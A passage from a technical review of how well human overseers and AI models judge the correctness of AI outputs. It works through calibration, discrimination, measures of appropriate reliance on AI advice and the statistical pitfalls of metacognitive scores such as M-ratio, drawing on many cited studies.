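This leaves 100% unchanged and turns 75% into 0%. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would have corrected the average, but she would still have given 70% to outputs that are always sound and 45% to outputs that never are.

The first overseer gives 90% to sound and flawed outputs alike, so no formula applied to her numbers can separate them. She needs better information or more skill to tell them apart.

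Machine learning engineers routinely rescale models' confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the simplest method they tried, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It adjusts a model's confidence with a single number and leaves the model's answers unchanged. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes choosing that number on held-out data.

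Rain forecasts for Niamey show how much rescaling can matter. The raw forecasts from the European weather centre's world-leading system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for stating the average chance of rain every day. Yet they had the second-best discrimination of the four methods that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared. Rescaling them would have cut their score to 0.200 and moved them from last place to first, with the other three methods left unchanged. The 0.200 is optimistic because the rescaling was fitted to the same 86 days it was scored on. One of the other three methods, a statistically corrected version of the same forecasts, scored 0.232.

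### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration and discrimination in people judging AI answers. The 301 American participants each read 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually accompanied by explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

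The participants never saw the models' own confidence. The researchers measured it as the probability a model assigned to the letter it chose or, for trivia, to the word "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table compares the models' confidence with that of the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations. AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one.

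| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The calibration gap is wide for the exam questions, where people trust the answers far too much, and narrow for trivia. The discrimination gap is wide for both. Under the equal-variance model, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a *d'* of only about 0.3.

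The choice of questions probably exaggerates people's overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who correctly believed that the model usually gets 85% right would look 22 points overconfident.

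The low AUC is harder to dismiss, but it comes from participants with little knowledge of the subject. When their final answer to an exam question differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They mostly had to judge an explanation by how it sounded, whereas a specialist could check its substance.

The researchers showed another 179 people explanations that they had varied in length and wording. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Length therefore acted much like a shift in response bias, making people more willing to believe both right and wrong answers.

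The wording in that experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To estimate what would happen if it were related, the researchers kept only the trials where the wording happened to match the confidence. People's AUC then rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their ECE fell for all three models. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "not sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. With GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried still gave an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. People became better at telling when the model was likely to be wrong, but their own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate. An overseer who only has to reject an answer or pass it on would still benefit.

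The models date from 2022 to 2024, but newer ones still show both problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.79 in mathematics when it rated its confidence after solving a problem, and 0.50 when it did so beforehand. These results concern the models' own confidence, so they don't show whether people have become better at judging the answers.

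### A less accurate AI that helps more

If an AI does state its confidence, its discrimination can matter more to the person using it than its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a formula for the trade-off. A person has her own answer, with a probability *h* of being right, and can switch to the answer of an AI with accuracy *a*. The AI's confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong, on a log-odds scale, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. An ideal person switches whenever the AI's confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. Her final accuracy is then

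$$h\,[\,a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\,] + a\,[\,1-\Phi(r)\,], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h) - \operatorname{logit}(a)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The first part covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers those where she follows the AI and it is right. The formula assumes that her errors are independent of the AI's.

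Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs and learned the right answer after every trial. The predictions below come from putting *h* = 55%, the participants' average accuracy without advice, into the formula.

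| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | Predicted accuracy with advice | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 57% | 78% |

People knew when to ignore the AI that was right only 55% of the time, and with its help they reached 78% accuracy, significantly higher than with the three AIs that were more accurate but had a lower AUC.

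An AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues measured in language models, so real trade-offs will be smaller. They may also be uncommon, because Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC across 102 variants of open language models on a reading test. The more accurate model usually had more informative confidence too. If a person is only guessing, they should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

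The formula also applies to a senior reviewer who can keep a junior's verdict or substitute her own. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a conference paper with the same theory, reports that in image-classification data, joint decisions improve when either the human's or the AI's confidence discriminates better.

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, propose that AI systems should tell users how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They concede that most people would not understand a meta-*d'* of 3.2, and suggest a display like a thermometer, or a demonstration of five to ten minutes with one good and one bad example. Their article argues for the idea without new data, and they call for tests of whether such a report helps more than stating the AI's accuracy.

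### Confidence in a cost calculation

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration must become a primary target in evaluating language models, because people can't trust outputs in medicine or law without it. The argument is strongest when someone multiplies the stated probability by the loss from an error. If a missed flaw is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a team should accept an output only when the probability that it is sound exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. The overseer who always says 90% therefore leads the team to reject everything. If ten of 100 outputs are flawed, this produces 90 false alarms, while accepting everything would miss ten flaws, which is as bad as 200 false alarms. Had she said 98% each time, the team would have accepted everything.

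A poorly calibrated overseer can lead a team to accept flawed outputs even with perfect discrimination. Suppose accepting a flawed output is as bad as rejecting a sound one, so the team should accept any output that is more likely sound than not. If 40 of every 100 outputs are flawed, and the overseer gives each of them a 75% chance of being sound, the team will accept all 40.

People usually argue that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. After rescaling, the second overseer's ratings lead to no mistakes, while the first overseer's best policy still results in a loss of 90. Good calibration also fails to make up for weak discrimination in a more realistic case. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding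 doubtful answers, the model has to discard 52% of its correct ones.

But rescaling requires a record of past judgments with known outcomes. Li and Steyvers's theory assumes that the person already knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and their participants could learn this from the feedback after every trial. A reviewer's employer rarely has that much feedback. The reviewer with 200 verdicts was right on 15 of the 30 that she rated 60%. Her true rate could be anything from about a third to two thirds, so we can't tell from her record whether 60% was too high. The record also goes out of date when the AI changes. If the overseer who always says 90% keeps saying it about a new AI that is right 60% of the time, she will be overconfident by 30 points.

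Each overseer's stated confidence also needs its own correction. Suppose a team rechecks every verdict with a stated confidence below 80%. A reviewer whose stated confidence is 30 points too high will hardly ever have her work rechecked, however well she ranks her own verdicts, while a cautious colleague will have nearly all of hers rechecked. Until the team has enough data to put both on the same scale, it would do better to recheck the least confident fifth of each person's verdicts.

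## Following good advice and refusing bad advice

When an overseer has already formed her own answer, checking the AI's output means choosing between her answer and the AI's. A dermatologist who thinks a mole is harmless, for example, must decide whether to change her diagnosis if an AI system calls the mole malignant. Researchers recreate this situation by having people answer a question alone, showing them the AI's answer, and then asking for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 used a similar procedure. Researchers usually call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to measure it.

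### Counting only disagreements

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the measures that about half of those studies use. These measures count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right.

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps her own | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
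| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in the first row in which she switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in the second row in which she keeps her answer. Keeping her answer means rejecting the AI's, so RSR is a hit rate and 1 − RAIR is a false-alarm rate, both calculated only from disagreements.

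Cases where the person's initial answer matches the AI's don't measure reliance, because the person would have given the same answer without the AI. Including them can be badly misleading. Suppose someone ignores the AI completely and answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether or not the AI is right. Her final answer matches the AI's in 80% of the cases where the AI is right, so she appears to follow most of its good advice, even though her RAIR is zero.

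### Why two rates are not enough

RAIR and RSR still depend on both the ability to recognise good advice and the willingness to switch. A person who switches in a random 30% of disagreements has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random, so only a higher total is evidence of ability.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. People who saw its answers without explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. These rates add up to 101%, and random switching would give 100%. They correspond to a *d'* of 0.04 and a *c* of −0.56, which means that people tended to reject the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless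 take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 38.9% and their RSR 69.5%, giving a *d'* of 0.23 and a *c* of −0.40. Schemmer and colleagues argue that these people weren't simply relying on the AI more, since that would have significantly reduced their RSR. The experiment was too small to establish this. Each participant judged 16 reviews and probably disagreed with the AI on about eight. The sum of the two rates rose by 7 points, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points in each group, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

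In other experiments, explanations seem to have changed people's willingness to follow the AI more than their ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but RSR was lower with them than with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

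### Ten datasets and a strong lean towards one's own answer

The largest of these comparisons, *Beyond AI advice* by Julian Berger and three colleagues, combines ten datasets covering 1,229 people and over 41,000 judgments. The tasks include diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders will be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%.

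People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. They therefore rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice:

$$d' = z(0.80) - z(0.66) \approx 0.43, \qquad c \approx -0.63$$

This calculation uses pooled rates, so it may not describe any one of the ten tasks. Berger and colleagues estimated *d'* and *c* for each dataset separately, and the results differed sharply. With fake hotel reviews, people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also followed too little advice. With book reviews, their bias was close to neutral. Overall, Berger and colleagues conclude, as the pooled figures suggest, that people discriminate poorly and take too little advice.

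The 34% may be somewhat too low. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the data don't include anyone's answers both before and after advice. Berger and colleagues inferred switching from the difference between the groups, and set it to zero wherever everyone without advice already agreed with the AI. Such agreement was probably more common when the AI was right.

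A *d'* of 0.43 also understates how well people could tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, because it leaves out what they had already achieved with their first answers. People initially disagreed with 13 of every 23 wrong AI answers and 21 of every 77 right ones. Treating each disagreement as a rejection gives a *d'* of 0.77. If nobody abandoned an answer that matched the AI's, their final answers rejected 45% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, for a *d'* of 0.79. Seeing the advice and reconsidering therefore added almost nothing to their sensitivity.

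Over all cases, *c* was about +0.5, so the same people who were quick to reject the AI in a disagreement were reluctant to reject it overall. This is because they could reject the AI only when they disagreed with it. In 10% of cases, both they and the AI were wrong. RAIR and RSR exclude these shared errors, but an employer who wants to know how many flawed outputs get past a reviewer has to count them.

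### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues compare giving people AI advice with a method in which no one has to judge that advice. One person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the method by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI.

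The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the smallest gain could easily be chance. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. Their *d'* was 0.48, hardly better than that of the people who received advice, but their *c* was +0.31 instead of −0.63. So most of the gain came from a shift in bias toward siding with the AI, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements. Tie-breakers, unlike people who receive advice, have no earlier answer to defend.

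Judging by the pooled figures, the second person may have been unnecessary for accuracy. Of 1,000 cases, 340 were disagreements. People with advice settled about 175 of these correctly, and tie-breakers settled about 210. Always siding with the AI would also have settled about 210 correctly.

Tie-breakers would do better if their errors were independent of everyone else's. On their own, the people in these datasets were correct about 69% of the time. With independent errors, a tie-breaker that accurate would have a *d'* of 2*z*(0.69), or about 1.0. The actual *d'* was half that, presumably because cases that mislead an AI also tend to mislead people.

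Berger and colleagues compared the method with advice that came with explanations or other information about the AI. The method did worse in three of 16 conditions, all involving fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is nearly guessing rejects many of the AI's correct answers. People who saw the AI's answer with a statement of its accuracy beat the tie-breaker method by 6 points. In the main comparison, the method was also about 12 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong. It also needs a second person for 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

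### When overriding the AI helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for a person's final say to improve on the AI. They call it human correction: when the final answer sides with the person against the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. The reasoning is simple if people never abandon an answer that the AI shares. Their final answers then differ from the AI's only when they override it, so

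$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = \Pr(\text{correct override}) - \Pr(\text{mistaken override})$$

The counterpart to this condition, algorithmic correction, requires that people switch to the AI's answer correctly more often than mistakenly. When both conditions hold, the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

If the AI is wrong in a share *q* of disagreements, human correction requires *H*/*F* to exceed (1 − *q*)/*q*. A reviewer must satisfy the same inequality to be more accurate than one who accepts every AI output. The pooled rates from *Beyond AI advice* do not satisfy it, because correct overrides made up 10.4% of all cases and mistaken overrides 13.9%.

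Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions in seven studies of clinicians, five of which used a simulated AI. Their published counts are also enough to calculate *d'* and *c* among disagreements.

| Task | Accuracy alone: AI / clinicians | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | *d'* | *c* | Together better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% / 76% | 91% | 84% | 0.3 | −1.2 | No |
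| Heart traces | 70% / 59% | 86% | 59% | 0.8 | −0.6 | No |
| Bleeding risk | 83% / 73% | 85% | 63% | 0.7 | −0.7 | No |
| Bowel lesions | 81% / 78% | 85% | 66% | 0.6 | −0.7 | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% / 83% | 78% | 66% | 0.3 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% / 77% | 64% | 23% | 1.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% / 79% | 90% | 19% | 2.2 | −0.2 | Yes |

Clinicians assessing bleeding risk had twice the *d'* of those assessing colitis, but only the colitis group improved on the AI. The colitis group started out more accurate than the AI and were right in most disagreements with it, so favouring their own answers did little harm. Human correction is therefore a good test of whether an arrangement works but a poor measure of an overseer's ability, because the same overseer could fail if the AI were replaced with a better one.

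In the four studies where clinicians failed to improve on the AI, they rejected 85% to 91% of the wrong advice they disagreed with. They failed because they also rejected 59% to 84% of the right advice. These counts point to a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

### A warning about errors

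Chatbots often display a notice that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a similar warning in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted 216 images, either into two types of geometric shape or into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. They worked alone in the first session and with advice from a simulated AI in the second. The advice was usually about 90% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% in the middle of the session. Everyone was told that the AI was good but might make some errors. Half were also told to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

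Peters and Scharlau used a Bayesian version of signal detection theory. Their *d'* measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, rather than good advice from bad. With advice, it rose by 0.85 in the warned group (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 in the other group (0.82 to 0.95). Peters and Scharlau conclude that the warning made performance slightly worse. The evidence is weak, because the intervals overlap and one of the four experiments favoured the warning. But the warning clearly didn't produce the improvement they expected.

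They also split the results by whether the advice was right. Warned participants gained a little less from right advice, by 0.13, and lost about as much from wrong advice as the others did. When the AI contradicted their earlier answer, the two groups switched at almost the same rates. Warned participants followed 74.4% of its right advice and 34.3% of its wrong advice, compared with 74.1% and 34.8% for the others. Both groups had a *d'* of about 1.05 for telling good advice from bad, and a *c* of 0.13.

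These people followed right advice more than twice as often as those in *Beyond AI advice*, possibly because they had given their first answers at least a day earlier and didn't have to back down from a choice they had just made. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions had at least two weeks between sessions, and they followed 77% of the right advice. The delay can't be the whole explanation, since the clinicians reading spinal X-rays followed 81%. A long delay also makes switching harder to interpret, because some people would have changed their answers without any advice.

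### Comparison with an ideal user

RAIR, RSR and *d'* all score a decision by its outcome. Suppose an overseer can recognise a type of case in which the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 20% of the time. She should follow the AI in every such case, but an outcome-based measure will count one in five of those decisions as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal user who has the same information and chooses whichever answer has the better expected payoff. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, and the appropriate level as the ideal user's share. To separate two kinds of loss, they imagine a second ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Reliance loss is the difference in payoff between the two ideal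 users. Discrimination loss is the difference between the second ideal user's payoff and the person's, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

If every right answer is worth the same, the pooled rates from *Beyond AI advice* can serve as an example. People followed the AI in about 97 of the 340 disagreements.

| User | Disagreements settled correctly, out of 340 |
|---|---|
| People with advice | 175 |
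| Always follows the AI | 210 |
| Same *d'* as people, best possible threshold | 215 |
| Ideal, but follows the AI only 97 times | 227 |
| Ideal | 340 |

The most generous benchmark assumes an ideal user who settles every disagreement correctly. Guo and colleagues use a benchmark of this kind for their main results and check it against a stricter one that groups similar cases together. On the generous benchmark, people lost 113 right answers because of how much they relied on advice and 52 because they were poor at telling good advice from bad, so reliance looks like the main problem.

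Signal detection theory suggests the opposite priority, because moving to the best threshold would gain these people only 40 right answers, and the other 125 would require better discrimination. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Reliance loss is how much a perfectly discerning user would lose by following the AI so rarely. The figure of 40 is more relevant to an employer who wants to know what she could gain by persuading her actual staff to follow the AI more.

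But Guo and colleagues' method also measures how much there was to gain, which *d'* does not. They reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan and found that even an ideal user would have scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the AI. Poor results in such an experiment are weak evidence of whether people and AI can work well together. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions, people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't help because of over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that following the AI too often caused very little of the loss, and that nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

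Their third reanalysis examines the answer-first design itself, using an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Answering first brought people's reliance closer to the appropriate level, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

Guo and colleagues' method measures losses in payoffs, so it also weights each mistake by how much it matters. If the AI and the overseer are equally likely to be right about a case, following the wrong one counts as almost no loss. RAIR, RSR and *d'* count that mistake as much as ignoring an AI that was almost certainly right. However, the tester has to estimate what an ideal user could have known about each case, which is difficult when every case is a different document or image. The method also assumes that the overseer chooses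 either her own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who reads both and writes a third.

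## What distorts measures of confidence sensitivity

Scores for how well an overseer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones also depend on other things, such as how easy the outputs were to judge. Rahnev measured these distortions in 17 scores, using six datasets with more than 1,000 people in all. Participants chose between two options, such as whether a grid held more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence in each choice.

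All 17 scores passed a basic test by getting worse when Rahnev altered 2% of the ratings, lowering confidence after right answers and raising it after wrong ones. In one dataset, meta-*d'* dropped from 1.14 to 0.98. The average drop was about one standard deviation of a score's random variation with 400 decisions, but only a third of that with 50, so a tester could easily have missed it.

The table gives results for seven of the scores. The first two columns of figures use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column gives day-to-day reliability with 400 decisions a day, where 1 would mean that each person's score was the same every day.

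| Score | Easy versus hard task | High versus low average confidence | Day-to-day reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-*d'* | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.71 |
| Difference in mean confidence | 1.81 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| AUROC2 divided by its expected value | −0.39 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| M-difference | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

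### Easy tasks and overcorrection

The four uncorrected scores at the top all rise steeply as the task gets easier. So if a new interface makes flaws easier to see, a higher AUROC2 is poor evidence that reviewers have become better at judging their own verdicts. It is still an improvement for a team that only wants to know which verdicts to recheck.

Dividing by *d'* removes most of this effect, though M-ratio still falls slightly on easier tasks (Cohen's *d* = −0.18). Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found the same slight fall in data on 6,912 people from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. M-ratio was lower by 0.08 for each extra unit of *d'*. To stop chance errors in *d'* from creating this pattern, Guggenmos calculated *d'* from one half of each person's decisions and M-ratio from the other. Some of the relationship may be real, and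 the distortion could even be larger than it appears. If people who are good at a task also tend to judge themselves well, this would raise M-ratio as *d'* increases and partly cancel the fall.

Subtracting *d'* corrects too much. A reviewer who picks her confidence ratings at random has a meta-*d'* of zero, so her M-difference is −1 on a task where her *d'* is 1, and −2 on one where it is 2. She appears worse on the easier task, although her ratings were useless on both. Her M-ratio is correctly zero each time. The same happens, to a lesser degree, to anyone whose M-ratio is below 1. With an M-ratio of 0.8, about the median in Guggenmos's data, M-difference should fall by 0.2 for each unit of *d'*, and he found a fall of 0.17. Rahnev and Guggenmos advise against using difference scores to correct for task ease.

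The logarithm of the M-ratio showed no linear relationship with *d'*, though a weak negative relationship remained when Guggenmos ranked everyone together. M-ratio estimates from Fleming's hierarchical model fell by 0.19 per unit of *d'*, more than twice as much as the ordinary estimates.

### Ratios on hard tasks

Because M-ratio is unstable when *d'* is close to zero, Rahnev recommends a *d'* above 1, or about 69% correct on a balanced test. Many oversight tasks are harder than that. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people judging language models' answers had a *d'* of about 0.3.

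A reviewer with a true *d'* of 0.3 and a meta-*d'* of 0.24 has an M-ratio of 0.8. With 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, the standard error of *d'* is about 0.18. Even with a perfect estimate of meta-*d'*, her estimated M-ratio will be 2.0 if the estimate of *d'* is one standard error too low, and 0.5 if it is one standard error too high. For a reviewer with a *d'* of 2 and the same M-ratio, errors of one standard error would give estimates of 0.9 and 0.7.

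Such extremes occur in real data. Among people with at least 400 decisions and a *d'* above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 decisions per person, these shares were 4% and 10%. He also simulated pairs of test sessions with 400 to 600 decisions each. The correlation between a person's two M-ratios was about 0.8 when accuracy was 80%, but about 0.4 when accuracy was 60%.

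Guggenmos raised every M-ratio below 0 to 0 and lowered every one above 1.6 to 1.6. This made scores from short tests somewhat more consistent, but made no difference beyond about 600 decisions. Where *d'* is very low, Rahnev suggests reporting an uncorrected score and a difference score together, since they shift in opposite directions as the task gets easier. If both favour the same interface, task ease alone is unlikely to explain the result.

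Both also recommend easier tasks, and Guggenmos suggests aiming for about 80% correct. This is sensible for psychologists, who can make a task easier by increasing a picture's contrast. But an employer who replaced subtle flaws with obvious ones would get a more stable M-ratio only for flaws that reviewers need little help finding. For hard flaws, it would be better to report how many mistakes the team would find by rechecking the least confident verdicts, which doesn't require dividing by *d'*.

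### Average confidence and response bias

In theory, a habit of giving high or low confidence ratings should not affect AUROC2, meta-*d'* or M-ratio. Rahnev tested this by recoding the same ratings to make people look more or less confident. Most scores, including M-ratio, rose with average confidence, while gamma fell.

For AUROC2, this is partly because rating scales are coarse. Suppose an ideal observer with a *d'* of 2 can only say "sure" or "unsure". If she is sure of 59% of her right verdicts and 14% of her wrong ones, her AUROC2 is 0.73. If she becomes more cautious and is sure of only 37% and 4%, her AUROC2 falls to 0.66, although her impressions are as good as before. A finer scale would reduce the difference.

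The dependence of M-ratio is harder to explain, and Rahnev says the causes are mostly unknown. One possible cause comes from the meta-noise model, whose lognormal distribution makes confidence cut-offs vary more the farther they are from the threshold for the verdict. Someone who reserves "very sure" for extreme cases would then use the least stable cut-offs.

This matters when an interface changes people's confidence. If a warning makes everyone less confident, M-ratio may fall a little even though people are basing their ratings on the same information. A tester should report average confidence beside the M-ratio and repeat the analysis with a score that depends less on average confidence. For this dependence, Cohen's *d* was only 0.09 for AUROC2 divided by its expected value and 0.001 for gamma divided by its expected value. However, the gamma ratio can be erratic. When *metasignal* (2026),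 a Python package for analysing confidence ratings, recalculated the precision of Rahnev's scores from a limited number of samples, the precision estimate for the gamma ratio sometimes had the wrong sign.

Response bias seems to matter less, but the evidence is limited. In the only suitable dataset, ten people made 4,900 decisions each while the experimenters changed the payoffs and the frequency of the two options. Their criterion shifted strongly, but none of the 17 scores changed significantly. Rahnev calls this result preliminary. It also may not apply to overseers with extreme biases, such as the language models that rejected more than half of the good restaurant recommendations.

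### Mixing easy and hard items

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 easy code changes and gets 95 right, then judges 100 hard ones and gets 55 right. She reports high confidence in all her judgments of the easy changes and low confidence in all her judgments of the hard ones. Within each group, her confidence doesn't help identify her mistakes, so her AUROC2 is 0.5 and her M-ratio is zero.

| Changes | Right, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Wrong, low confidence | AUROC2 |
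|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0 | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0.50 |
| All | 95 | 55 | 5 | 45 | 0.77 |

When all her verdicts are analysed together, 75% are right and her AUROC2 is 0.77. If she judges flawed and sound changes equally well, her *d'* is 1.35 and her meta-*d'* is about 2.45. Her M-ratio is therefore 1.8, even though she has only noticed which changes were hard.

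Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found this inflation in an experiment with a much narrower range of difficulty. A computer continually adjusted the contrast of a pattern to keep 31 people at about 71% correct. Rahnev and Fleming compared each person's score at their most common contrast with their score at all contrasts together. The wider range raised average AUROC2 by 0.034 and M-ratio by 0.178, with no significant change in *d'*. People who saw more varied contrasts had more inflated scores.

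Code changes and documents vary far more than these patterns, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did. An M-ratio above 1 in such a test could easily come from mixing such varied items, rather than from mistakes that reviewers noticed after submitting their verdicts.

Confidence that follows difficulty can still help a team choose what to recheck. Rechecking the 100 low-confidence verdicts in the example would find 45 of the 50 mistakes. But a rule that sent every hard change to a second reviewer would find the same 45 without asking anyone how sure they were. A team that can recognise hard changes by their length or the files they touch should check whether reviewers' confidence adds anything to such a rule.

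Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one level of difficulty or, failing that, scoring each level separately and averaging the results. Separate scoring requires more verdicts, because 200 spread evenly over four levels leave only 50 for each. A comparison of two interfaces needs at least the same mix of difficulty for both. Even with identical items, difficulty may vary more under one interface than the other, because tiredness and learning also make some verdicts harder than others.

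### Certifying one reviewer or comparing two interfaces

Rahnev measured reliability in two ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation between people's scores on their odd-numbered and even-numbered decisions. Across the 17 scores, it averaged 0.42 with 50 decisions, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Test-retest reliability compares the same people's scores on different days. For M-ratio, it was 0.23 with 100 decisions a day and only 0.42 with 400.

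The split-half figures are much higher than those of Guggenmos, who found correlations of 0.6 or less for M-ratio with fewer than 400 decisions. He calls this test-retest reliability, but he also compared two halves of the same data. Below 400 decisions, a person's score on one half was on average no closer to their score on the other half than to the group average. Rahnev replies that many experiments in the Confidence Database mix several conditions, which may have lowered the correlations, and that large datasets with a single condition give a fairer picture.

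Rahnev's own results give some reason to doubt that 100 decisions are enough. If M-ratios from 100 decisions were as consistent as a split-half correlation of 0.85 implies, a longer test would have removed little noise. Going from 100 to 400 decisions a day would have raised the day-to-day figure from 0.23 to at most about 0.26, but it rose to 0.42. The comparison is rough, because the day-to-day figures come from one dataset and the split-half figures from three, but it favours Guggenmos's more pessimistic estimates.

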